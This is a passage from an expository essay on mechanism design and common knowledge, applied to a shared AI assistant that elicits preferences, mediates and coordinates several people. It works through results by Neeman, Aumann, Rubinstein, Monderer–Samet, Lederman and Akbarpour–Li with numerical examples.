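Neeman identified a problem that would remain even if people shared a prior, didn't mind risk and never colluded. The assistant learns from the bets what Alice *believes* about Bob, and infers from that how much she values the upgrade. This works only if people with the same beliefs always have the same values. Suppose a third kind of person has no use for the upgrade but believes others will want it, just as confidently as the people who want it do. If Alice and Bob each bet that the other values it, the assistant still doesn't know whether either of them does. Given their bets, their values are independent, so each can again leave the other to pay.

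In a large group, this is enough to prevent the purchase. Neeman proved that if a person with any given beliefs could value the purchase at any amount, including zero, and the cost grows in proportion to the group's size, the chance that a voluntary mechanism can finance the purchase falls to zero as the group grows. This happens even if the purchase is worth far more than it costs, because each report has so little influence on the decision that most people can safely claim the purchase is worth nothing to them.

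Economists usually treat beliefs and tastes as independent, and it seems odd to assume that an assistant could deduce what Alice wants from what she thinks of Bob. But in Neeman's two-person example, a small exception to this assumption causes only a small loss, which shrinks to zero as the third kind of person becomes rarer. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, found that the assumption holds in almost all models with a fixed finite number of types, but is not typical once one allows common priors over every possible hierarchy of beliefs.

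### When the AI does not know what people believe

In 1987 Robert Wilson urged game theorists to stop assuming that people's probabilities about each other are common knowledge. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, take his advice as the starting point for a decade of work on mechanisms that require less common knowledge.

The central result of *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) concerns mechanisms that must keep people honest whatever they believe about each other, about each other's beliefs, and so on. When the assistant's rule specifies exactly one outcome for each combination of facts, it meets this demand if and only if it is ex post incentive compatible. If honesty is Alice's best choice whatever Bob knows, it is also her best choice on average under any beliefs about what he knows. Conversely, a rule that keeps Alice honest under any beliefs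 must keep her honest when she is certain of what Bob knows, and this has to hold for everything he might know.

The same is true when the rule allows several outcomes, as long as the assistant can use any payments. This can fail when the payments must balance, because the assistant may then be able to choose among the acceptable outcomes based on what people believe.

When people's values don't depend on each other's information, ex post incentive compatibility is the same as dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. VCG, posted prices and picking a decision-maker at random meet this condition. The mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet and the bets in the upgrade example don't, because they use people's beliefs about each other.

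Zhou (2025) studies a designer with partial knowledge, who knows how likely some parts of people's private information are but not others. The designer judges each mechanism by its worst case. One application is an auction where the designer knows how bidders' values are distributed but not what bidders believe about each other.

### When one person's information matters to another

Alice knew what the time slot was worth to her without asking Bob. But if Bob has seen the order book, she may need his information to know what changing suppliers is worth to her. Honesty is much harder to guarantee when what an option is worth to one person depends on what another person knows.

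*The Limits of Ex Post Implementation without Transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2022) gives an example with two people, a safe option and a risky one. Suppose staying with the supplier is worth 0 to both Alice and Bob. Each has a private clue about the benefit of switching, a number from −1 to 1. The value of switching to each person is their own clue plus half of the other's. The table shows two cases in which Alice's clue is −0.3.

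| Bob's clue | Value of switching to Alice | Value of switching to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

Bob wants to switch in both cases. If the assistant switched in one and stayed in the other, he would always report the clue that led to switching. So it must make the same decision in both, even though Alice wants different things in each. Feng and colleagues show that comparisons like this link all the possible pairs of clues. Without payments, the only rules that get people to report truthfully are therefore to always switch or to always stay.

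Having the assistant decide from Alice's clue alone doesn't help. It would stay whenever her clue was −0.3, and she would regret her honest report if Bob's clue turned out to be 0.9, so the rule isn't ex post incentive compatible.

The result holds as long as each person gives the other's clue some weight, but less than they give their own. If each cared only about their own clue, or about both clues equally, the assistant could switch exactly when both of them wanted to.

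Payments help when a single number can capture each person's information, since some efficient rules are then honest ex post. But Alice may have learned separate things about the supplier's finances, quality and staff. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved in *The Limits of ex post Implementation* that when each person has several pieces of information that matter to the others, the only deterministic rules that are honest ex post are generically the constant ones. "Generically" means that exceptions, such as when people care only about their own information, require special coincidences.

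One such coincidence concerns how people trade off different pieces of information. Jehiel and colleagues show that, for any rule that isn't constant, certain rates at which one piece makes up for another must be the same for everyone. For example, if Alice thinks a little more financial strength makes up for a lot of lost quality and Bob doesn't, there may be no set of payments that keeps both of them honest.

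A common prior may not be enough either. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998) found that with several such pieces of information, efficient mechanisms are Bayesian incentive compatible only in similarly special cases.

These results apply mainly to decisions that affect everyone. Feng and colleagues note that rules that elicit honest reports are often possible when an assistant divides up private goods and people don't care what the others get. So an assistant could probably allocate time slots this way but not choose a supplier. To choose a supplier, it would have to accept a weaker guarantee or ask Bob for evidence it can check.

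### Learning from what people do

An AI can also learn what people want by watching them. In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person whose goals it doesn't know at first. Both do better if the robot learns these goals, so the person has no reason to mislead it. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot acts for several people and tries to maximise their total payoff, but each of them would like it to give their own wishes more weight.

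Many learning methods lead an AI assistant to imitate the average of what people demonstrate. Suppose Alice wants the assistant to spend 60% of its time on customer service, and Bob spends 20% of his time on it. If Alice demonstrates 60%, the average is only 40%. She can raise it to the 60% she wants by spending all her time on customer service while the assistant is watching.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues tested a program that works out such exaggerations for people moving around a small grid. Someone who valued two kinds of square almost equally did best by being honest with the robot when the other person valued one of those kinds, but by misleading it when the other person valued a third kind. A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), proves that a computer can find the best exaggeration efficiently for one widely used family of learning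 methods, so people can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to protect them.

The remedy in both papers is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. If Alice has to work with the supplier she picks while the assistant is watching, a misleading choice leaves her with a supplier she values less. In the earlier vote, she valued A at 0.55 and B at 0.40. Suppose each person now uses their chosen supplier for a year, and then the assistant picks one for everybody for the next year. If she picks A, she gets 0.55 in the first year and expects 0.33 in the second, a total of 0.88. If she picks B, she gets 0.40 in each year, a total of 0.80, so she honestly picks A.

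This doesn't always work. If she valued A at 0.50 and B at 0.45, she would still do better by picking B, since 0.90 is more than 0.83. With three people and three options, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues calculate that a third of all possible preferences can give someone a reason to mislead when a vote affects the voter only by influencing the robot. The share falls to a ninth when people's own choices matter to them as much as the robot's.

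People have no incentive to mislead the robot if they care enough about what they get while demonstrating. Suppose payoffs are whole numbers and a person gives β times as much weight to what she gets while demonstrating as to what the robot does later. A misleading choice then lowers her total payoff by at least β, before counting any gain from the robot. If β is more than she could gain from the robot, she will be honest. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues state the condition as β > M, where M is the most anyone can get from a single step. That condition is enough only if the robot takes one step, because over ten steps it could bring her up to ten times as much.

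The condition is hard to meet. In the version by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, people demonstrate repeatedly and the robot then acts once. If the best option is worth at most 1 and beats the next best by at least 0.1, each person must demonstrate more than 20 times to guarantee honesty. An assistant that watched its users for a week and then worked for them for a year would instead act for much longer than it observed.

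Honest demonstrations also reveal only people's favourites, so the robot may miss compromises, just as it would if it picked a decision-maker at random. Both papers propose letting each person benefit from a given option only once. People who prefer good things sooner then choose their favourite first, their second favourite next, and so on, which reveals their whole ranking. With K options, the total value of the best option is at most on the order of √(K log K) times the average total value of the robot's choice. This guarantee assumes that each person's values for the options add up to the same total, so it doesn't address how to compare someone who cares a great deal with someone who hardly cares.

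When their own choices matter enough, people need to know their own payoffs and how much those choices matter compared with what the robot will do later, but not what the others want or how the robot learns. The designer also has to know how the two compare, to judge whether the demonstrations can be trusted.

Even an honest demonstration is limited by what the person knew at the time. If Alice avoids a supplier because of a rumour that Bob's order book would have disproved, an assistant learning from her behaviour may wrongly conclude that she dislikes the supplier.

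## What must people know about each other in order to coordinate?

People who are honest and want the same result can still fail to achieve it if they cannot predict what each other will do. David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was perhaps the first to make this point explicitly. Game theorists usually describe successful prediction as a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's action is the best reply to what the others do. It is less obvious what people have to know to reach one.

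### What rationality alone allows

Suppose Alice and Bob each write half of a report, and the assistant can join the halves only if both use the same file format, A or B. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the formats match and 0 if they don't. It is common knowledge that both are rational, which here means each takes the action with the highest expected payoff given their own beliefs.

Alice might choose A because she expects Bob to choose A, because she thinks he expects her to choose A, and so on. Bob might choose B for equally consistent reasons. An action is rationalizable if someone could take it while everyone's rationality is common knowledge. To find the rationalizable actions, one deletes every action that is not best under any belief, then every action that was best only if somebody took a deleted one, and repeats this until no more can be deleted. In the format example, no action is deleted,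 so common knowledge of rationality does not rule out a mismatch.

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann proved that if people share a prior and their rationality is common knowledge, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. This means that if a mediator drew a combination of actions from a known distribution and told each person only their own part, nobody could gain by disobeying. In the format example, someone told to use either format must think it at least 50% likely that the other person will use the same one, so averaged over the prior, the formats match at least half the time. With different priors, Alice and Bob could mismatch every time.

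A shared assistant could act as the mediator. Suppose Alice and Bob want the same hour of its time. If both give way, they share the hour and each gets a payoff of 6. If only one insists, that person gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they get nothing. The assistant picks one of the three outcomes in which somebody gives way, each with equal probability, and privately tells each person what to do. Someone told to give way thinks the other is equally likely to give way or insist, so she expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from insisting. Someone told to insist knows that the other will give way, so she gets 7 from obeying and would get 6 from giving way. Each expects 5 on average, compared with 4.67 in the equilibrium where both choose at random without a mediator. For this to work, both have to believe that the assistant draws the outcomes with the probabilities it announced.

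### When do people's beliefs form a Nash equilibrium?

If everyone is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, and nobody needs to know what anyone else knows. More often, people are unsure what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call a person's probabilities for the others' actions a conjecture. They ask when conjectures form an equilibrium, treating Bob's uncertainty about Alice as though Alice were choosing at random with the probabilities Bob assigns to her actions.

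Two people's conjectures about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if the payoffs, both people's rationality and both conjectures are mutual knowledge. Suppose Bob thinks Alice might choose A. He knows that she is rational, what her payoffs are and what she expects him to do, so A must be a best reply to what she expects. The same reasoning applies to every action that either of them thinks the other might take, so each conjecture contains only best replies to the other. The proof uses neither a common prior nor common knowledge.

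For three or more people, Aumann and Brandenburger require a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures, although mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality is still enough. One reason is that Alice and Bob could otherwise have different conjectures about Carol, leaving no single random choice to attribute to her. When people have a common prior and their conjectures are common knowledge, the agreement theorem rules out this difference.

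Carol might also think that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated, whereas people in a Nash equilibrium choose independently. In an example from the same paper, Alice and Bb each choose heads or tails. Alice gets 1 if they match and Bob gets 1 if they differ, so in equilibrium each chooses at random with even odds. Carol can take a payment of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. The bet is worth 1.5 in equilibrium, so she should take the 2. But if she thinks there is a 75% chance of a match, she values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. She still thinks Alice and Bob are each equally likely to choose heads, and they think the same of each other, so nobody disagrees about either person's choice.

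This can happen even when people have a common prior and know each other's conjectures, and adding any finite number of further levels of mutual knowledge does not prevent it. It can also happen when the conjectures are common knowledge but people have no common prior. It cannot happen when people have a common prior and their conjectures are common knowledge. In that case, Carol's conjecture is the same in every state that common knowledge leaves open, whatever she does there, so under the common prior her action is independent of the other two people's actions. The same argument applies to Alice and Bob.

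Knowing what other people expect is a strong requirement. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might meet it by knowing the sales statistics a dealer uses to predict how customers bargain, but they put little weight on the example. Dekel and Gul ended their survey dissatisfied with justifications of Nash equilibrium that assume this kind of knowledge.

### AI systems with different builders

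These conditions are harder to meet if Alice and Bob each have their own AI system, built by different developers, and the systems have to deal with each other. Jesse Clifton, who has studied conflict between AI systems, describes two problems that could arise.

Two AI systems may fail to coordinate because they have learned different equilibria. In Clifton's example, two systems repeatedly play a game in which one of them should give way. If they take turns, their average payoffs are 1.75 and 0.5. If the first system instead gives way in 12 of every 19 rounds, both average about 0.9. Either arrangement could count as fair. If each developer trains a system against copies of itself, one system may learn to take turns while the other learns to equalise payoffs, and they may clash when they meet.

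Clifton calls the other problem prior selection. Harsanyi's model of games with private information assumes that the players share a common prior, but nothing ensures that two developers will give their systems the same one. Suppose Alice's system demands resources worth 40 from Bob's system and threatens to do damage worth 100 if Bob's system refuses. The threat could be a bluff, so Bob's system should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 40% likely to be real.

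Alice's developer assumed everyone would put this chance at 60%. Her system, which is committed to carrying out the threat, therefore expects Bob's to give in. But Bob's developer chose 20%, so his system expects to lose only 20 by refusing, and it refuses. Alice's system then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If both developers had used 60%, Bob's system would have given in, and if both had used 20%, Alice's would not have made the threat.

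Different priors only partly caused this disaster. If Alice's system had known that Bob's used 20%, it would have expected a refusal and made no threat. The developers could therefore have prevented the disaster by credibly disclosing their systems' priors. Clifton suggests that developers agree beforehand on a method for forming probabilities in high-stakes encounters, such as choosing the estimate that best fits the data both systems have seen. Averaging the systems' reported probabilities would work less well, because Bob's system would gain by reporting a lower probability than it actually used.

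Even allies may need to know each other's strategies. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) analyse Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see everything relevant to their moves. In the situation they study, Bob can learn something extra from Alice's move if he knows her strategy, but Alice can safely make the move only if she knows that he knows her strategy. They also prove that parties who must all agree on one of two values need common knowledge of one another's strategies.

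### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, it will suffer a disastrous defeat. The generals have made no plan and can communicate only through messengers, who may not get through. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), this was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

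Suppose a procedure sometimes led to an attack but never let one general attack alone. Consider an attack that follows the fewest delivered messages possible. The sender of the last delivered message doesn't know that it arrived, so he would have attacked even if it had been lost. The other general would then have attacked too, because the procedure never lets one attack alone. The generals would therefore have attacked after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was already the smallest possible. This argument doesn't apply if they attack without receiving any messages, but the problem rules that out.

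*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains the result in terms of common knowledge. Under a correct procedure, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking too. So whenever they attack, both know that they are both attacking, and any fact that both know whenever it is true is common knowledge. But *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that if there is no limit on how long a message may take to arrive, the generals can never have common knowledge that one has arrived.

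The proof assumes that neither general may ever attack alone. Most people would accept a small risk of acting alone for a large enough benefit, but they may still be unable to coordinate.

### Handing a task to a shared AI

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) replaced the generals' demand for certainty with probabilities and payoffs. The version here uses the numbers from *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) with a different story.

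Alice and Bob each hold half of a task. Each can hand their half to a shared AI or keep it. The AI can do the task only if it has passed a test and receives both halves. It has a 50% chance of passing.

| Choice | AI passed, other hands over | AI passed, other keeps | AI failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Handing over is worthwhile only if there is at least a 2/3 chance that both the AI has passed and the other person hands over.

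Only Alice learns the test result. If the AI passed, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Alice and Bob then each see how many messages their own computer sent.

1. If Alice's computer sent nothing, she knows that the AI failed, so she keeps her half.
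2. If Bob's computer sent nothing, either the AI failed (probability 0.5) or it passed and Alice's first message went missing (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). He therefore puts the chance of failure at 10/11. Even if Alice would hand over in the other case, he can expect at most 1/11 × 1 − 10/11 × 2 = −1.73 from handing over. He keeps his half.
3. If Alice's computer sent one message, either that message went missing (0.05) or it arrived and Bob's confirmation went missing (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045). The probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19. In the first case, Bob's computer has sent nothing, and by step 2 he keeps his half. She can expect at most 9/19 × 1 − 10/19 × 2 = −0.58 from handing over, so she keeps hers.
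4. If Bob's computer sent one message, either his confirmation went missing (0.045) or Alice's next message did (0.0405). The probabilities are again 10/19 and 9/19. In the first case, Alice's computer has sent one message, and by step 3 she keeps her half. He can expect at most −0.58, so he keeps his.
5. If Alice's computer sent two messages, there is a 10/19 chance that Bob's sent only one, and by step 4 he then keeps his half. She keeps hers, and the same argument applies to every higher number.

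So Alice and Bob never hand over the task, even after twenty messages, when they both know that the AI passed, know that they both know it, and so on through many levels.

A more reliable network doesn't help, even if it loses only one message in a million. When someone gets no reply, it is always slightly more likely that their message was lost than that it arrived and the reply was lost. Each person therefore thinks it more than 50% likely that the other didn't get their last message, and neither can accept more than a 1/3 chance of acting alone.

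The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* reaches the same conclusion using different payoffs. *Faulty Communication* extends that conclusion to messages with more realistic timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

### How much common belief is enough?

Alice and Bob can solve the problem by switching off the confirmations, so that Alice's computer sends one message and Bob's sends nothing back. If the AI passed, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob received the message. If he hands over whenever it arrives, her expected payoff from handing over is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Once the message arrives, Bob knows that she will hand over, so his expected payoff is 1. When the AI passes, they now succeed 90% of the time.

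In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replace knowledge with belief of probability at least p. Their test for common p-belief resembles Aumann's test for common knowledge. An event E is common p-belief if some event F is true and, whenever F is true, everyone gives probability at least p to each of E and F.

With one message and no confirmations, F can be the event that the AI passed and the message arrived. Alice then gives F probability 0.9 and Bob gives it probability 1. It is therefore common 0.9-belief that the AI passed, and 0.9 is more than the 2/3 they need.

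With automatic confirmations, the possible states form a sequence, each with one more message than the last. For any F, someone in its earliest state assigns a probability of at least 10/19 to the state just before, which is outside F, and so at most 9/19 to F. However many messages arrive, then, it is common p-belief that the AI passed only if p is at most 9/19, or about 0.47.

More information can thus reduce common p-belief, as *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) points out. Morris also shows that a weaker notion, which allows people to ignore some of their information, is the right one for approximate versions of the agreement and no-trade theorems. This notion is less useful for choosing actions, because once Alice has seen that no confirmation came, she would do worse by ignoring this than by acting on it. She and Bob therefore have to switch the confirmations off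 in advance.

Monderer and Samet also showed that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, reduced this bound to 1 − p. The proof considers, for each person, the set of states in which that person gives F probability at least p. Let q be the prior probability of the disputed event, conditional on the states that belong to both sets. Each person gives those shared states probability at least p on average, so each posterior lies between pq and pq + (1 − p), and the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

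An example by Neeman shows that the limit cannot be lower. For p = 0.9, its states 1, 2 and 3 have prior probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Alice can tell only whether the state is 3, and Bob can tell only whether it is 1. In state 2, Alice is certain that the state is 1 or 2, while Bob assigns this event a probability of 0.9. These posteriors are common 0.9-belief and differ by 0.1.

The limit can help diagnose a disagreement. If Alice says 60%, Bob says 20%, and these numbers are common 0.9-belief, a common prior could explain at most 10 points of the 40-point gap. The other 30 must come from different priors or from the failure of another assumption, such as when Alice and Bob doubt each other's reasoning.

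An assistant cannot establish common p-belief by asking about each chain of beliefs separately. In another of Morris's examples, six states are equally likely. Alice's cells are {1,2}, {3}, {4} and {5,6}, and Bob's are {1,3,4} and {2,5,6}. Let E be {1,2,3}, let the true state be 3, and count someone as believing a claim if they give it probability at least 0.6. Alice believes E, Bob believes that she does, she believes that he believes that she does, and so on without end. The same holds for the chain that starts with Bob. Yet E is not common 0.6-belief. Alice and Bob both believe E only in states 1 and 3. State 3 is the only state in which they both believe that they both believe E, and Bob gives that state probability 1/3, which is below 0.6. Every separate chain can hold without common p-belief because two claims can each be likely without being likely to be true together.

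### Which equilibria survive small doubts?

If it were common knowledge that the AI had passed, both handing over and keeping would be equilibria. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris asked in 1997 which equilibria survive small doubts about payoffs. They call an equilibrium robust if every model in which the payoffs are almost certainly the usual ones has an equilibrium where people almost always act as they do in the original one.

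Nobody ever hands over, even if the AI passes 99% of the time and only one message in a thousand goes missing. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, he puts the chance that the AI failed at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or 91%, and keeps his half. The rest of the induction then works as before. If neither of them had learned anything about the test, both could have handed over, with an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97.

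Keeping is robust because it requires less confidence in the other person. Alice prefers to keep her half whenever she thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that Bob will keep his. Kajii and Morris proved that an equilibrium between two people is robust if, for some probability p below 1/2, each person's action is best whenever they think the other will take their equilibrium action with probability at least p.

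Their proof limits how much a small doubt can reduce common belief. Suppose each person knows whether their own payoffs are the usual ones, and somebody's are not with probability d. For any p below 1/2, the usual payoffs are then common p-belief with probability at least 1 − d(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). If d is 1%, this lower bound is 98% for p = 1/3 but only 74.5% for p = 0.49. At p = 1/2 the formula divides by zero, and a tiny doubt can spread through every level of belief, as in the e-mail game.

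A designer may therefore achieve more by reducing the loss from acting alone than by improving communication. Suppose that when the AI has passed, someone who hands over alone can take their half back and loses only 0.5. Handing over is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1/3 chance that the other person will too. This holds for Alice even with automatic confirmations. If her computer has sent one message and Bob hands over whenever he has received a message, her expected gain from handing over is 9/19 × 1 − 10/19 × 0.5 = 0.21.

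Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2007. They started from what particular people believe, rather than from a model in which the usual payoffs are almost certain. They showed that for any action that is rationalizable for Alice, there are beliefs arbitrarily close to hers, through any finite number of levels, under which that action is the *only* rationalizable one. The theorem assumes that for every action there is some conceivable situation in which that action is best whatever the others do.

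In the e-mail game, keeping is the best choice when the AI fails, and this makes keeping the best choice in every later state. A different situation can do the same for handing over. Suppose the AI has certainly passed, but there is a 60% chance that Alice has a contract that makes handing over best for her whatever Bob does. If she has no contract, her computer starts an exchange like the earlier one, except that each message has a 60% chance of going missing. If Bob hears nothing, the chance that she has the contract is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 5/7. Handing over then gives him an expected payoff of at least 5/7 × 1 − 2/7 × 2 = 1/7, so he hands over. If Alice's computer has sent one message, there is a 5/7 chance that Bob has heard nothing and will hand over, so she hands over too. The same reasoning applies after each further message, so both hand over however many messages arrive.

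After many messages in either game, Alice and Bob both know that the AI has passed and that their payoffs are the usual ones. Each also knows that the other knows this, and so on for many levels. Yet they keep their halves in one game and hand them over in the other. An assistant could not predict which they would do by asking about their first five levels of belief.

This is consistent with Kajii and Morris, whose models make the usual payoffs almost certain from the start. In the contract example, the usual payoffs have only a 40% chance, and ten messages arrive about once in 24,000 cases. How much the result matters in practice depends on whether beliefs that differ only at, say, the hundredth level can count as "close", since few people have beliefs at that level. The result also requires that a situation like the contract be conceivable, and the rules of a shared assistant might exclude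 such situations.

### Do people coordinate without common knowledge?

Lederman thinks it would be absurd for the generals to refuse to attack after seventeen messages. In experiments on close variants of these games, many people choose the equivalent of attacking or handing over after only a few messages.

One explanation is that people lose track of the levels and treat the matter as common knowledge. Lederman accepts that some may, but argues that a general who keeps perfect track could still reasonably attack. A general who has received a fourth message could reason that any sensible person would attack after three, so the other general will attack and attacking is safe.

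This reasoning conflicts with the induction, which assumes common knowledge of rationality. In the task game, step 2 requires only that Bob be rational. Step 3 requires Alice to know this, step 4 requires Bob to know that she knows it, and each later step adds another level. If the players lack the knowledge required at some step, the argument stops there.

Lederman shows with numbers how this can happen. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice is impulsive and hands over as soon as she knows that the AI passed, without considering what Bob will do. Otherwise, she hands over only after her computer has sent two messages. If Bob's computer has sent one message, there is a 10/19 chance that hers has sent one and a 9/19 chance that it has sent two. He therefore puts the chance that she hands over at 0.6 × 10/19 + 9/19 = 15/19, and expects 15/19 × 1 − 4/19 × 2 = 7/19 from handing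 over himself.

Now suppose Alice is not impulsive, but thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob reasons this way. By the same calculation, she hands over the task once her computer has sent two messages. If Bob knows that she is this careful, he also waits for two. Both are then rational and know that both are, but they don't know that they both know it. They still hand over the task. Lederman can extend the model to any finite number of levels of such knowledge. On this view, common knowledge of rationality is only a convenient simplification, and people can be rational without it.

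The most popular models of the experimental results also assume that people reason only a limited number of steps about each other. This supports Lederman's suspicion that common knowledge of rationality is the false assumption, though Lederman claims only that *some* background assumption of common knowledge is false.

In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman goes further and argues that people never have common knowledge of anything. In his example, two ideal reasoners in a game show look at a sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone or when the mast is too short pays $100.

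Both players can plainly see that the mast is tall enough, but people see heights slightly differently. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to one player, then for all he knows, it looks 299 cm tall to the other. If it did look 299 cm tall to her, then for all she knew, it would look 298 cm tall to him. After about 200 such steps, the chain reaches 100 cm. So the players don't have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though few facts could be more public.

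Some philosophers reject the claim about perception, arguing that people sometimes know that a thing looks exactly the same to someone else. If this were true of both players at even one height, the chain would stop.

Another reply, at least for this game, is that the players need only common p-belief. The prize is so large that pressing is worthwhile if there is more than a 1/11 chance that the other player will press. Suppose masts of all heights are about equally common, errors of perception are no more than a few centimetres, and both players press whenever the mast looks at least 150 cm tall to them. If it looks exactly 150 cm tall to one player, she is sure that it is over 100 cm and thinks there is about an even chance that the other will press. Pressing is then worth about 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 to her. So the players can coordinate without common knowledge of the height,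 even if their rationality is common knowledge. The p they need is only about 1/2, which is too low to count as belief in the ordinary sense.

Others object to calling common knowledge a simplification. When physicists ignore friction, their predictions get better as the real surface gets smoother. But in the e-mail game, adding levels of mutual knowledge brings people no closer to what they would do with common knowledge. This is a good objection to treating many levels of knowledge about the test as common knowledge. It doesn't apply to Lederman's model, in which a few messages are enough for people to coordinate once they have some doubts about each other's rationality.

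People easily have those doubts, but AI systems might have fewer of them. Two copies of the same model that could inspect each other's reasoning might come much closer to common knowledge of rationality than Alice and Bob. If so, they would be more likely to follow the induction to its end and never hand over the task.

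## Can the AI supply the common knowledge that is missing?

A shared assistant can speak to Alice and Bob together, keep a secret for one of them, or run a program that both have read. These abilities can help when people have private information or don't know what the others know, but they don't give people the same prior. Suppose Alice and Bob have read the same report, and Alice puts the supplier's chance of failing at 0.9 while Bob puts it at 0.1. The assistant can make their disagreement common knowledge, but they will still disagree.

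### Telling everyone at once

As with the news about the late lecturer, an announcement creates common knowledge only if everyone can see that everyone has heard it. A message to a group chat comes close to this. Separate messages may fall far short, even if everyone receives the same words.

The task from the previous section shows the difference. Alice and Bob should each hand over their half only if there is at least a 2/3 chance that the AI has passed its test and the other person will hand over theirs. Suppose the assistant posts the result in a group chat, and each of them has a 90% chance of reading it in time. If Alice reads that the AI passed, she thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob has read it and will hand over his half, so she hands over hers. Bob does the same if he reads it.

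Now suppose the assistant writes to Alice and Bob privately and doesn't tell either of them whether it has told the other. If each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other knows, neither hands over their half, even though both know that the AI passed.

The group chat works because its member list shows Alice that Bob can see the post and shows Bob that Alice can see it. The assistant could also create common knowledge through private messages if it stated in each one that the other person was receiving an identical message, and if it was common knowledge that the assistant says this only when it is true. Just telling Alice that Bob knows the result would not be enough, because Bob would not know that Alice knows he knows it.

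Strictly, an announcement only makes it common knowledge that the assistant made the announcement. If Bob doubts that the assistant read the test correctly, the result is not common knowledge. An announcement also reveals the information, which can be a mistake. In Wilson's insurance example, Alice, Bob and Carol could no longer insure each other once they all knew the state.

### Using information without revealing it

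A mediator can act on information without announcing it, by collecting a private report from each person and sending each a private recommendation. Koessler and Skreta trace the standard theory of what such a mediator can achieve to work by Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges in the 1980s. In a communication equilibrium, nobody can gain by misreporting to the mediator or disobeying its recommendation. People can reach through such a mediator any equilibrium outcome they could reach by talking in some other way.

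The assistant may have to keep its recommendations private as well as the reports. When Alice and Bob wanted the same hour of the assistant's time, Alice obeyed a private instruction to give way because Bob might be about to insist. If the assistant announced that both should give way, she would insist and get 7 instead of 6. Bob would be tempted to do the same, so the arrangement would fail. With private recommendations each expects 5, while public ones cannot give both of them more than 4.67. Alice and Bob therefore need common knowledge of the assistant's rule for choosing recommendations, but each should see only their own recommendation.

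They also have to trust that it follows the rule. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, show how a mediator could cheat undetected. Suppose Alice bids $100 in a second-price auction and the next bid, which should set her price, is $60. The auctioneer can charge her $99 without her noticing, because for all she knows somebody bid $99. Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules safe if everything each participant sees has an innocent explanation. A procedure is credible if whoever runs it cannot gain from any safe departure.

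The VCG mechanism has the same weakness. In the supplier dispute, it charged Bob the $30,000 that switching would cost Alice. If that money goes to the company that runs the assistant, the company gains by telling Bob that Alice reported $39,000, a plausible figure. Once Bob suspects this, he has a reason to understate his savings, which the mechanism is designed to prevent.

Akbarpour and Li studied auctions that maximise revenue and charge only the winner, where bidders know their own values and have no information about anyone else's. Such an auction can have any two of these properties but not all three: everyone bids just once, bidding honestly is a dominant strategy, and the auction is credible. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing a rival bid, but bidders don't want to bid their true values.

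An auction with a rising price keeps both sides honest but takes many rounds. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything up to $100, and only one bidder is left when the price reaches $60. If the auctioneer pretends that a rival is still bidding until the price reaches $70, there is a 1/4 chance that the last bidder will drop out first, so the auctioneer would expect 0.75 × $70 = $52.50 instead of a certain $60.

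Sharing information openly is a simpler safeguard where people don't need secrecy. Akbarpour and Li note that the problem disappears if bidders announce their bids publicly at the same time. Similarly, if Alice and Bob both see the posted price of 1/2 for Bob's time slot, the assistant can't charge Alice 0.6, pay Bob 0.4 and keep the difference, as it could if it quoted the price to each of them separately.

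### What silence can reveal

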